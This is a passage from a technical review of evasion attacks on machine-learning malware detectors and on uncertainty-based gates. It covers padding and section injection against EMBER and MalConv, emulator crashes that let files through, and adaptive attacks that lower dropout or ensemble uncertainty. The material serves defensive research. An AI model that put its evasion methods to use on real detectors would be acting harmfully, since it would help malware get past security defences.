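A file built to evade the main pathway may also evade a network that reads the file's bytes directly, even though the two share no feature extraction. Song, Li and colleagues (2020), in *MAB-MALWARE*, built an attack that treats each pairing of a file change with some inserted content as an option with an unknown success rate, and favours pairings that have worked before. Once a file evades detection, the attack removes every unnecessary change. With access only to the detector's labels, it got 74.4% of malware past the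 EMBER tree model and 97.7% past MalConv, the raw-byte network. More than 80% of the files built to evade one of these models also evaded the other.

The two models have different inputs and architectures, but padding with benign content was the most important change against both. Song and colleagues conclude that both models depend on the overall distribution of bytes.

A raw-byte fallback also raises more false alarms. In *SLIFER*, Ponte, Trizna and colleagues (2024) tested both models on files from 2022. Each detected about three-quarters of the malware, but MalConv flagged 4.8% of benign programs and the tree model only 0.3%. But raw bytes have one practical advantage, because a network that never parses the file can't crash on a malformed one.

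### Runtime behaviour

Padding and injected sections never execute, so they should not change a record of what the program does. To check this, Song and colleagues applied single changes to 50 malware samples and ran the altered files in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records behaviour. Of 225 altered files, 217 (96%) behaved as before. An attacker who uses such changes to evade a static main pathway has therefore made little or no progress against a behavioural fallback.

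They also prepared evasive versions of 30 ransomware programs and ran them against three commercial antivirus products. Two products blocked the programs when they ran. The third let all 30 encrypt the disk, although its online version detected every one. A behavioural layer can therefore stop files that have evaded a static one, but its effectiveness varies a lot between products.

The main objection to using dynamic features as the fallback is their lower accuracy. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) collected 67,000 malware samples, 100 from each of 670 families, along with 16,611 benign programs, and ran them all in a sandbox. Static features gave better results than dynamic ones, and combining the two was only marginally better than using static features alone. Missing behaviour was a large part of the problem.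 A program may do nothing because it is waiting for a click or has detected the sandbox, which leaves the model with little information. Dambra and colleagues had already discarded samples that showed no behaviour, so the comparison, if anything, favoured dynamic analysis.

However, none of this malware had been altered to evade a detector, so the study resolves only the question about ordinary accuracy and leaves the other two open. Two models can make similar errors on ordinary malware but quite different ones once an attacker has optimised files against one of them.

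### SLIFER: signatures, static models and emulation

SLIFER is a Windows detector with a behavioural last stage, and Ponte and colleagues tested it on attacked files. A file passes through four modules in order:

1. About 2,700 signatures, which are rules that match patterns found in known malware.
2. MalConv, which reads the first megabyte of the file.
3. The EMBER tree model.
4. Nebula, a neural network that reads a log of the program's behaviour in an emulator.

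SLIFER stops analysing a file as soon as one module flags it, and labels the file benign if none does. It has no uncertainty gate, so a file that a static model confidently scores as benign can still reach the emulator, which wouldn't happen in OBELISK. This design is slow for benign files because they have to go through every stage. SLIFER took 6.3 seconds on average for a benign file and 0.2 seconds for a malicious one.

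Emulation barely improved detection on ordinary files. It raised the detection rate from 88% to 89% on the newer of two datasets and left it at 94% on the older one, while false positives rose on both. With thresholds set for similar false-positive rates of 6% to 7%, the full SLIFER pipeline detected 92% of the newer malware, compared with 95% for the tree model alone. The extra stages are therefore justified only if they help against attacks.

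To test the attack, Ponte and colleagues took 1,000 malware samples that the tree model detected and ran GAMMA against that model, with at most 100 queries per file. Section injection produced 388 files that evaded the tree model, and padding produced 469. They then ran the whole pipeline on these files.

| Configuration | Detected after section injection | Detected after padding |
|---|---|---|
| Full SLIFER | 86% | 87% |
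| Without emulation | 76% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 77% |
| Nebula alone | 45% | 44% |

The full pipeline missed 14% of the files with injected sections, or about 54 of the original 1,000. This is a good result, because the pipeline's best static model had already failed on all of these files. Emulation accounts for 10 percentage points of the detection rate and signatures for 15. SLIFER would have caught the remaining 61% with either emulation or signatures removed.

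Signatures caught some files by accident, because benign sections that GAMMA injected happened to match a rule. One rule fires when a file contains several manifests, where a normal program has one. Another fired because a supposedly benign donor program apparently contained malicious code. But only 20 files newly matched a rule after the attack, while signatures caught about 58 that would otherwise have been missed, so at least 38 of those must have matched a signature from the start. An attacker who checked the files against public rules could avoid the accidental matches, but would have to alter the original malware to avoid the others.

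Adding content to a file can also stop a signature from matching. Some rules apply only to files below a certain size, to limit false alarms, and two files escaped detection because padding took them over that limit. A designer who uses signatures as a fallback should look for such conditions.

### Why injected content changed the behavioural score

Nebula's detection rate fell only from 47% to 45% under section injection, which supports the argument that static changes do not affect a program's behaviour. Some individual scores still fell, and Ponte and colleagues traced this to the emulator. It appears to name each program after the file's hash, so any change to the file also changes the result when the program looks up its own name. Calls that return the time or a thread number also gave different results from run to run, and some samples received a different score just from being run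 again.

In these cases, incidental values in the log changed the model's output even though the malware behaved the same way. A designer could give every program the same name, set the clock to the same time for each run and remove incidental values from the log before classification, then check that repeated runs of one file give the same score.

### Files that crash the analysis

Half of the injected files that got past SLIFER did so because the emulator failed on them. When a file crashes one module, SLIFER passes it to the next, and if the last module also fails, SLIFER labels the file benign. Labelling those files malicious would have raised detection under section injection from 86% to 93%. But it would also have raised false positives on ordinary files in the newer dataset from 6.4% to 26%, because many benign programs crash the emulator too. Ponte and colleagues chose the benign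 label for that reason, but acknowledged that it could be harmful in practice.

The attack doesn't seem to have caused the crashes, since Nebula failed on about 35% of these samples before the attack and 34% after it. The earlier failures did no harm because the tree model flagged every file before it reached the emulator. Once the attack stopped the tree model from flagging these files, the failures could let them through undetected. A malware author could also deliberately look for code that crashes the emulator. Ponte and colleagues suggest sending files that crash it to a group of models that need no parsing, which would avoid labelling them all malicious or all benign.

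All these figures come from a transfer attack on one module. Nobody optimised files against the signatures or the emulator, so 86% is an optimistic estimate of how the defence would do against an attacker who knows the design. Resetting the thresholds raised the figure to 88%, but the attack had targeted the tree model's old threshold of 0.82, not the new one of 0.44.

### Features an attack must preserve

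Another approach is to look for features that malware needs to work. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied malicious PDFs and called a feature conserved if changing it alone breaks the malicious function. For instance, a PDF that runs a script on opening needs an object that holds the script and an entry that triggers it.

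One of their detectors used 6,087 features, each recording whether a certain path exists in the document's structure. They attacked it with EvadeML, which inserts, deletes and swaps objects and uses a sandbox to check that the result is still malicious. The detector withstood the attack on only 16 of 100 files, while a classifier trained on just the eight conserved features withstood it on all 100.

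A classifier that uses only those eight features is much less accurate on ordinary documents. At a false-positive rate of 4%, it missed 11% of malicious files, which Tong and colleagues call impractical. When they used standard statistical selection to cut the full set down to eight features, only three were conserved. The best statistical clues are often things that malware writers never bothered to fix, such as a missing author name, and an attacker can change those immediately.

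Conserved features can also fail if the extraction code doesn't recognise them. The PDF format allows names to be written in hexadecimal codes, so Tong and colleagues rewrote "/JavaScript" and similar names that way. The documents still worked and the malware still needed its script, but the parser didn't recognise the rewritten names, so a detector built on four conserved features no longer caught any of the documents.

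Conserved features worked better as a constraint on training. Tong and colleagues kept all the features but generated training attacks that left the conserved ones unchanged. This raised the first detector's robustness to EvadeML from 16% to 87%, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The same method produced a detector that withstood the hexadecimal attack on 98% of files. Detectors retrained on EvadeML's output did very well against EvadeML, but most failed completely against an attack that only added features. For a fallback, conserved features are therefore better used to guide the training of a larger model.

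### Scores that added content cannot lower

A monotonic classifier's score never falls when a feature rises. If x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′). If the classifier already detects a file, an attacker who can only raise features, for example by adding imports, cannot make that file evade detection. Microsoft notes that an attacker would have to remove malicious features instead.

Incer and colleagues first had to adapt the features to the monotonic constraint. They reversed the signature feature, so that it is 1 when a trusted signature is missing. Malware authors often use packers, which hide a program's contents, and can easily switch between them, so a single feature now records whether any packer was present. An attacker can also replace an ordinary import with one that the program loads while running, so the two kinds share a feature. They kept eight of the 13 feature categories,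 some only in part, and then trained boosted trees under the constraint.

At a false-positive rate of about 1%, the monotonic classifier detected an average of 61.9% of malware over five test periods, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary classifier using all features. Both the constraint and the loss of features contribute to the gap. The guarantee doesn't extend to new malware. The classifier trained on files up to March 2013 detected 57% of the malicious files that came next, but only 44% of those from June 2014, when it also raised more false alarms.

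Much of the lost accuracy can be recovered by running both classifiers and flagging a file if either one does. In one such combination, the monotonic classifier detected 56% of malware and the pair detected 73%, at a false-positive rate of about 1%. The changes that Incer and colleagues considered easy cannot hide the 56%, but they can hide the other 17%. Both models must run on every file. If the monotonic model ran only when the other model was uncertain, detection of the 56% would no longer be guaranteed, because the monotonic model would not run on files that the other model confidently misclassified.

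*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to program behaviour recorded in execution logs. Each new line in the log can raise but never lower the estimated probability that the program is malicious, so malware can't make itself look safer by adding harmless-looking activity. It can still evade such a model by recognising the sandbox and staying idle, because the log then contains no incriminating lines.

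### Detectors robust by construction

Gimenez and colleagues generalize this idea. Let M be the set of transformations available to the attacker, and suppose that none of them lowers any feature extracted by φ. If transformations in M can turn program P into P′, then φ(P) ≤ φ(P′). A monotonic classifier f then gives f(φ(P)) ≤ f(φ(P′)), so a program above the detection threshold stays above it. They also prove a converse, that any detector robust to M can be rewritten as a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features.

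They chose 40 features by hand, including the number of sections and the number of imported functions, and left out proportions such as the byte histogram. They then ran eight attacks, with a minute for each, on 200 malware samples that each detector had recognised. In the table, AUC is the probability that a detector scores a random malicious file above a random benign one, and robustness is the share of samples that no attack could hide.

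| Features | Model | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | boosted trees | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | monotonic boosted trees | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 chosen by hand | monotonic boosted trees | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, without features the attacks lowered | random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| EMBER, recombined by ERDALT | neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |

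Most of the improvement comes from the choice of features. Making a model monotonic doesn't help if its features are unsuitable, as the second row shows, because an attacker can still dilute EMBER's proportions. The random forest on 40 features is far harder to evade than the best EMBER model, though its AUC is about three points lower. Only the monotonic version has proven resistance to evasion, and its AUC is poor. The random forest's 100% in the fifth row was measured only against the attacks tested.

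ERDALT learns which combinations of features are harder to manipulate. Suppose an attacker can replace the Windows function CreateFile with the equivalent CreateFileEx. The count of CreateFile calls falls and the count of CreateFileEx calls rises, but their sum stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns such sums from examples of attacks, and a monotonic network classifies the result. ERDALT's robustness therefore depends on how complete those examples are.

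The model's AUC of 94.6% doesn't show how much malware it would detect as a fallback at a false-positive rate of 1%, because AUC averages over all thresholds. The 40 features are hard to change only for attackers without the malware's source code, such as criminals who rent finished malware and run it through an off-the-shelf tool. The malware's author can change them by restructuring the program and compiling it again.

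### Hand-crafted features in image recognition

Outside malware detection, Xue, Wu and Abhayaratne (2025) studied image recognition in *On the adversarial robustness of hand-crafted features*. They used wavelet scattering, which describes an image through fixed filters at several scales instead of learned ones, and found that small adversarial changes affect these features less than those of a deep network. They used this difference to compute a score that identifies attacked images, with an average accuracy of 87.28% across several attacks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

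This is direct evidence that two sets of features built in different ways can react differently to the same attack. But the score requires both sets for every image, so it saves no computation. An average over attack types also doesn't show how well the score would work against an attacker who optimises against both sets together.

Designing features by hand does not guarantee robustness either. *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) re-examined a network with a hand-designed first stage modelled on V1, the first area of the primate cortex to process vision. Under a fair comparison, the network classified only about 10% of attacked images correctly, less than adversarial training achieves. Removing any one component of the first stage left the network with no robustness.

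### Two fallbacks compared

Suppose the main pathway is the EMBER tree model and the candidate fallbacks are Nebula with its emulator and Incer and colleagues' monotonic classifier. Both fallbacks need to run the program, so neither obviously takes less computing time.

| Question | Nebula | Monotonic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of changing the features | adding harmless activity is easy; removing essential activity is hard | additions achieve nothing; the attacker must remove imports or activity |
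| Does one change move both pathways? | padding and injection barely affect it | it shares imports with EMBER, but additions cannot lower its score |
| Detection on ordinary files | 41%, with 0.8% false positives | 62%, with 1.0% false positives |

Suppose the gate escalates 1,000 files, of which 100 are malicious. At these rates, Nebula catches 41 of the malicious files and raises 7 false alarms. If the system treats emulator failures as malicious, Nebula catches 86 but raises 189 false alarms. The monotonic classifier catches 62 and raises 9 false alarms.

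On these figures, the monotonic classifier is the better choice, particularly against attackers who only add content. But the rates come from different collections, with Nebula's files dating from 2022 and the monotonic classifier's from 2011 to 2014, so a designer should measure both on the same escalated files. Nebula's result also depends heavily on the emulator, which failed on 45% of the malware. Nebula detected about 75% of the malware that did run, with a false positive rate still near 1%. If the failed files resemble the rest, a more reliable emulator would put Nebula ahead.

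## Choosing the gate: uncertainty measures and attacks on them

The uncertainty score determines which attacks the fallback can catch. The available scores differ widely in computing time, but all of them work only if a manipulated input leaves the main pathway uncertain. The main tests of this condition used images, not programs.

### Five scores and their costs

| Score | Formula for u(x) | Work per input | Requirement |
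|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability | 1 − max p_c | one pass | any model that returns a score |
| Dropout variance | average of ‖q_t‖² − ‖average of q_t‖² | 10 to 50 passes | a neural network |
| Ensemble disagreement | the same, over separate networks | one pass per network | several training runs |
| Distance to class centres | min ‖z(x) − e_c‖ | one pass | special training |
| Evidential score | −Σ (α_c/S) · log(α_c/S) | one pass | special training |

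Here p_c is the probability the model assigns to class c. The list q_t contains all the class probabilities from pass t, or from network t in an ensemble, and ‖q_t‖² is the sum of their squares. The vector z(x) is the network's internal representation of the input, and e_c is the centre of class c in that representation.

The top-class probability requires no extra computation and suits both boosted trees and neural networks. OBELISK's gate uses this measure. Some systems use the entropy, −Σ p_c · log p_c. With only two classes, both measures rank inputs by uncertainty in the same order, so a malware detector gains nothing by switching between them.

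Dropout variance takes far more computation. On Trust-Raw Override's network, 30 passes need about 7.4 times as many multiplications as one pass if they reuse the first layer's result, and 30 times as many if they don't. The measure is the sum of the variances of all the outputs. If one pass gives a file a malware probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, the result is 0.08, twice the variance of the malware probability alone. Thresholds from ten-class image models therefore don't carry over to a malware detector.

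An ensemble replaces the random dropout with networks trained separately from different starting weights. Using five networks requires five training runs and five passes per file.

Measuring distance to class centres takes only one pass through a network trained to gather each class around its own centre. The best-known version is Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ). A related score, kernel density, compares the input with the training examples of the predicted class rather than a single centre. This comparison can take longer than dropout. If a class has 300,000 training files and the last hidden layer has 128 units, as in Trust-Raw Override, a full comparison takes about 38 million multiplications, twelve times as many as one pass through the network.

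An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence, zero or more, for each class. Adding 1 to the evidence for class c gives α_c, and the total S = Σ α_c measures the overall amount of evidence. The class probabilities are α_c/S. A file with no evidence either way has α = (1, 1), and a file with strong but conflicting evidence might have α = (50, 50). Both get a malware probability of 0.5, but S is 2 for the first and 100 for the second. The entropy in the table ignores that difference, so on a two-class detector it again ranks files by how close their score is to 0.5, and any advantage over an ordinary network has to come from the training.

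### Why manipulated inputs might look uncertain

The usual argument starts from the idea that natural images lie on a thin surface, which researchers call the data manifold, within the space of possible images. A change that fools a network but is meaningless to a person should push the image off that surface, into a region where the network had no training examples. A model that recognises unfamiliar regions would then be uncertain about the altered image.

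Some theory supports using uncertainty as the gate. Gal and Smith (2018) proved that an idealised model has no adversarial examples if it meets two conditions, and that idealised Bayesian neural networks meet both. These networks average over all the weights that fit the training data, weighted by their probability. In an experiment on synthetic digits with a near-ideal network, uncertainty followed the true density of the images, and attacked images lay off the data manifold. Dropout only approximates such a network, so the proof does not cover the gates that designers can build in practice.

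Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on the same assumption and described three places where an attacked image might end up:

1. Far from the natural images of the class that the network now predicts. A density score should notice this.
2. Close to those images and far from the decision boundary.
3. Close to those images and also close to the boundary, where dropout variance should be high.

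The second case, a confident error, is the difficult one, and malware attacks tend to lead to it. For example, GAMMA adds content that moves a file's features towards those of benign software. The argument about meaningless changes doesn't apply here either, because the added content comes from real programs.

### Attacks that take no account of the gate

Feinman and colleagues tested dropout variance, with 50 passes, on several image collections, including MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The table gives the share of attacked images with a higher dropout variance than their originals.

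| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Repeated small steps, stopping when the label changes | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Repeated small steps, continuing well past that point | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA, which alters a few pixels strongly | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| C&W | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Most of these attacks raised the uncertainty. But when the attack continued after the label had changed, the variance rose for only 4% of CIFAR-10 images. For the other 96%, the network's uncertainty was no higher for the wrong label than it had been for the right one. The attacker needed only a few more steps and no knowledge of the detector. The extra steps increased the average distance between the altered images and the originals from 0.48 to 2.14.

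The density score decreased on 98.8% of those images, which made up for some of this weakness. A detector that combined both scores had an AUC of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. It learned how to weight the two scores from examples of the same attacks, so these figures are only weak evidence about other attacks. They also don't show how many attacks the detector would catch at a low false-positive rate.

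A better-known figure, that dropout variance catches 96% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%, comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). Carlini and Wagner re-implemented Feinman and colleagues' detector and ran it on MNIST against two weak attacks, FGSM and JSMA. They used a threshold of 0.02 and 30 passes, and found that using more than 20 passes made little difference; Trust-Raw Override makes ten. Against their stronger C&W attack, the detector caught 75% of attacked images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) wrongly attributes the 96% figure to Feinman and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10.

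### Making every sampled network wrong

Those results still assume an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner next attacked it with full knowledge, and their first attempt failed. They treated "detected" as an extra class, which would win whenever the uncertainty U(x) exceeded the threshold τ. Its score was

(1 + U(x) − τ) · max Z_i(x),

where the Z_i are the network's logits, its raw outputs before it converts them to probabilities. They then ran the C&W attack against this combined model. The detector still caught 60% of the attacked images.

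C&W uses a single constant to balance the size of the change against the need to fool the model. U(x) depends on probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no constant worked well and the search kept getting stuck. A defender who stopped testing here would have concluded that the gate was fairly robust.

The second attempt left uncertainty out of the objective altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew K random dropout patterns, which gave them K fixed networks, and looked for one small change that fooled all of them:

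minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ_j ℓ_j(x′)

Each term ℓ_j falls as network j's logit for the attacker's chosen class rises above its other logits, down to a limit set by the confidence parameter κ. If K is large enough, networks with new dropout patterns will very probably predict that class too. When they all do, the variance is close to zero and the gate does not send the input to the harder-to-manipulate features. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

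The adaptive attack on Trust-Raw Override also averaged over dropout patterns, so the missing uncertainty term may have mattered less than the 50-query limit.

The attacker did have to change the images more. The next table gives the average distance between the original and altered images when the attacker knew the design.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.05 | about 0.2 |
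| Extra class for attacked images | 2.26 | less than 5% more |
| Separate detection network | 2.31 | less than 5% more |
| Detection network on inner layers | no figure | 34% more |
| Kernel density | 3.81 | ineffective even against the plain attack |
| Dropout variance | 3.68 | 1.1, about five times as much |

The other five detectors, which relied on principal component analysis, a statistical test or blurring, added no protection against an informed attacker. Kernel density required slightly larger changes than dropout variance on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images had a higher density than their originals. Dropout variance was the only one of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner did not consider completely broken. It increased the size of the changes an attacker needed on CIFAR-10 fivefold, but they were still invisible to a person.

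The attack also worked without access to the target's parameters. When Carlini and Wagner prepared images on one MNIST model and tried them on another trained on different data, 90% succeeded. Allowing 15% more distortion raised this to 98%. An attack that must work for any dropout pattern is similar to one that must work on an unknown model, which explains why it transfers well and needs larger changes.

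Forcing an attacker to make larger changes offers less protection for malware, because the attacker has little reason to keep changes small. The attacker is limited by the need for a working file with the right features, and none of these experiments tested whether such a file exists. A designer who chooses dropout variance because of the fivefold increase should first check that the increase makes evasion harder for the files the detector will see.

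### Attacks on the uncertainty itself

Kathrin Grosse and colleagues proposed a stricter goal for the attacker in 2018. As Ledda and colleagues describe it, their High-Confidence Low-Uncertainty attack looks for a change δ that meets two conditions:

- the model's probability for the wrong class exceeds 95%, and
- the uncertainty of x + δ is no higher than that of the original x.

The second condition does not depend on the gate's threshold, so the attacker does not need to know it. If the prediction for the original malware was certain enough to skip the fallback, the prediction for the altered file is too. A good main pathway's predictions will be certain enough for most of the malware it detects. Changing the threshold would not stop the attack unless the gate then sent the original malware to the fallback.

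Ledda and colleagues studied attacks on the uncertainty score alone, whether or not the label is correct. Their general objective is

minimise γ · U(x + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε,

where ε limits the size of the change. With γ = 1 the attack lowers the uncertainty, so that the system trusts an answer it should have checked. With γ = −1 it raises the uncertainty, which can flood the fallback with unnecessary work. They tested only the first kind, in three versions:

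- The minimum-variance attack reduces the spread of the repeated predictions directly.
- The auto-target attack pushes the average prediction towards the most likely wrong class.
- The stabilising attack pushes the average towards whichever class is already the most likely.

The stabilising attack reinforces a file's existing label, so it would not make a correctly classified file evade detection. But it could help a malicious file that the detector already labels benign. In the earlier worked example, the padded file was already classified as benign, and only its high variance sent it to the fallback. An attacker who then reinforced the benign label would reduce the variance and get the file past the gate.

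During the auto-target attack, variance rises until the prediction flips, then falls once the wrong class is well ahead. This fits Feinman and colleagues' results, in which uncertainty was usually high for inputs from attacks that stopped at the flip, but often not for those from attacks that continued past it.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. The stabilising attack lowered uncertainty more than direct minimisation of the variance did. Ledda and colleagues rank the scores as follows:

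| Score | Result under attack |
|---|---|
| Dropout variance | most robust overall; variance still fell to about 10⁻⁴ |
| Distance to class centres (DUQ) | fooling the label also lowers the uncertainty, so the attacker faces no trade-off |
| Ensemble of five networks | least robust; variance fell to about 10⁻⁶ |

The ensemble's result surprised Ledda and colleagues, because ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout on ordinary data. A likely reason is that an attacker can optimise against all five networks exactly, whereas dropout draws new random patterns of dropped units for every input. Ledda and colleagues expect larger ensembles to be more robust but to need more computation.

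The difference between dropout and ensembles may not matter much in a deployed gate, because 10⁻⁴ is already far below a threshold such as 0.02. In another test, Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 images with 900 images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with different classes, and attacked the CIFAR-100 images. When the attack was allowed to change these unfamiliar images enough, the models became more certain about them than about the familiar CIFAR-10 images. A gate would then have wrongly escalated the familiar images first, and a different threshold could not have corrected that.

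On this evidence, dropout variance is modestly more robust but needs many more passes. If those passes take longer than the fallback itself, it makes more sense to use the top-class probability and use the time saved to escalate more files. None of the tests suggests that a small ensemble is worth its extra training.

### What adversarial training does to uncertainty

One possible defence is to make the uncertainty score harder to manipulate. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary adversarial training, which is designed only to keep labels correct, also does this. They published a revised version in *Pattern Recognition* in October 2025.

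Their theoretical argument covers two classes and a very large training set. Let z be the true probability of the first class. Standard training leads the model to output z itself. In adversarial training, an attacker can shift the output by up to β during training, and the best output becomes

α = z − β(2z − 1).

For example, if z is 0.95 and β is 0.2, the model outputs 0.95 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.77. Adversarially trained models are therefore underconfident. An attacker who wants a very certain output has to move the model's output further, and one who wants maximum uncertainty has to reach the decision boundary, which adversarial training makes harder.

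Ledda and colleagues measured the effect by attacking 23 published robust models, trying both to raise and to lower each model's entropy. The uncertainty span is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can reach.

| Collection | Reliable results | Average span | Maximum possible entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14 models | 0.34 to 0.92 | 2.30 |
| ImageNet | 8 models | 1.35 to 2.27 | 6.91 |

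Another CIFAR-10 model had a span of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues consider that result unreliable because the model's design interferes with gradient-based attacks. The ranking covers only adversarially trained models, so it does not measure their improvement over an undefended model.

A model with a small span can still make a poor gate. The model with the smallest reliable span was uncertain about nearly everything, attacked or not, and classified only 52% of attacked images correctly. Underconfidence also causes a gate to escalate more files. A gate that escalates files with a top-class probability below 0.9 would accept the output of 0.95 in the example above but escalate the output of 0.77. The designer would have to lower the threshold to limit how many files reach the fallback, and that would reduce the protection.

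A more relevant test is whether uncertainty still separates inputs the model cannot classify from those it can. Ledda and colleagues added images from unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and attacked them to lower their entropy. Before the attack, the AUC for distinguishing these images from familiar ones was between 0.82 and 0.84 for six robust models. With changes of up to 8/255, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five of the models and to 0.35, below the chance level of 0.5, for the sixth. For most models, adversarial training prevented the complete reversal seen in undefended networks, but the remaining separation would be a weak basis for a gate.

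All these results concern entropy. Ledda and colleagues leave variance-based scores to future work because robust models with dropout or other Bayesian features are hard to find.

### Evidential adversarial training

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, tested several kinds of adversarial training on a gate's task of accepting reliable answers and passing on the rest. Some methods improved accuracy under attack but made the uncertainty ranking worse. For example, compared with ordinary adversarial training, a method called IKL-AT raised accuracy from 68.1% to 69.9% but also raised selective error from 7.85 to 8.00. These figures are averages over four ways of varying the training images.

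Selective error here means AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. It is the percentage of all inputs that the gate accepts and the model gets wrong, averaged over thresholds from accepting nothing to accepting everything. Lower values are better.

Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), uses the evidential network described above and changes how it learns. For each training image, the procedure:

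1. fits the evidence to the correct label on the unaltered image,
2. searches for a small change that distorts the evidence as much as possible, whether or not the label flips, and
3. penalises the difference between log α for the original and log α for the altered image.

Because the penalty uses log α_c, it measures relative changes in α_c. If no log α_c moves by more than ρ, no class probability can change by more than a factor of e^(2ρ), which is 1.22 for ρ = 0.1. That limits how far an attack can move the entropy. But the limit holds only for inputs on which training kept the evidence stable, and training cannot guarantee this for new inputs. In one set of experiments, removing the penalty reduced average accuracy from 71.5% to 20.1%.

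EV-AT reached an accuracy of 71.84% and a selective error of 6.52, averaged over unaltered and attacked CIFAR-10 images. TRADES-AWP, the best earlier method in the comparison, had 70.29% and 7.68. The attack was AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8/255.

Selective error depends on both how often the model is wrong and how well its uncertainty identifies the errors. The two can be separated, because a gate that accepted every correct answer before any wrong one would have a selective error equal to half the square of the error rate. The last column below gives this value under attack for models trained with basic image variations.

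| Training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked | Selective error, attacked | Lowest possible at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3 | 11.7 |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3 | 9.6 |
| EV-AT | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7 | 10.0 |

EV-AT is slightly less accurate under attack than IKL-AT but ranks its errors much better. Its advantage over ordinary adversarial training comes from accuracy, since both are within about 0.7 of the best possible ranking. A designer whose main pathway is adversarially trained may therefore already have a reasonable uncertainty score.

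These rankings look better than those in the tests on unfamiliar images, and the choice of attack is a likely reason. AutoAttack searches for any misclassification without trying to lower the uncertainty score, so many of its successes can lie close to the decision boundary. An attacker who knew about the gate would push inputs further past the boundary to lower the score. Even against AutoAttack, TRADES-AWP in one setting could accept only 26% of attacked images while keeping errors to at most 5% of accepted answers. The other 74% would have gone to the fallback.

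EV-AT suits a gate because it adds no passes at prediction time. But the experiments cover only small changes to small images, and attacks on files are not limited to small inputs or small changes.

### From robust detection to robust classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, showed that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, though a very slow one. Designers can use this theorem to check claims that a gate catches nearly all attacks.

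In this setting, a detector either gives an input a label or rejects it. It is robust at x up to distance ε if it labels x itself correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Given such a detector and a possibly altered input x̂, the slow classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use that input's label.
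3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. The detector is correct on every input it accepts within ε of x, so if it accepts x̂, its label is correct. If it rejects x̂, the search in step 2 must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any input x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x, so its label is correct too. The slow classifier is therefore robust at x up to ε/2.

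The construction needs no new training data, but step 2 is impractical for a neural network because it requires searching an enormous space. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust up to ε/2 gives a slow detector robust up to ε. If computing time is ignored, a reject option can therefore at most double the distance that a system tolerates.

The theorem applies to a gate if escalation counts as rejection. Suppose a developer claims that a gate misses at most 5% of attacks up to distance ε and escalates 1% of unaltered inputs, and that the main pathway is wrong on 3% of unaltered inputs. These failure rates add up to at most 9%, so the claim implies that a classifier exists that is correct on at least 91% of inputs under every attack up to ε/2, without any fallback. If the best known classifiers are far less accurate under such attacks, the developer has either made a major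 advance in robust classification or tested against weak attacks.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers more robust than any then known. One CIFAR-10 detector had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at a distance of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that distance. Feinman and colleagues' results implied robust accuracy of at least 43% at a distance of 1.35, compared with 36% for the best classifier. Most of the developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

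Such claims could still be true under the theorem. A slow classifier might be more robust than a fast one, which would allow a detector to exceed the known results. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by a shortage of training data than by computing time. Results from defences with mathematical guarantees also fit the theorem closely. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images to perturbations of up to 4/255, and a certified detector was robust on 37% to perturbations of up to 8/255.

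The theorem covers only the main pathway and the gate, so a fallback with better features can still make the whole gated system more robust. The theorem also counts every escalated clean input as a failure, although in a gated system such an input only takes longer to process. For example, a gate that escalates 40% of clean files could catch every attack, and the theorem would imply a robust classifier for only the other 60%.

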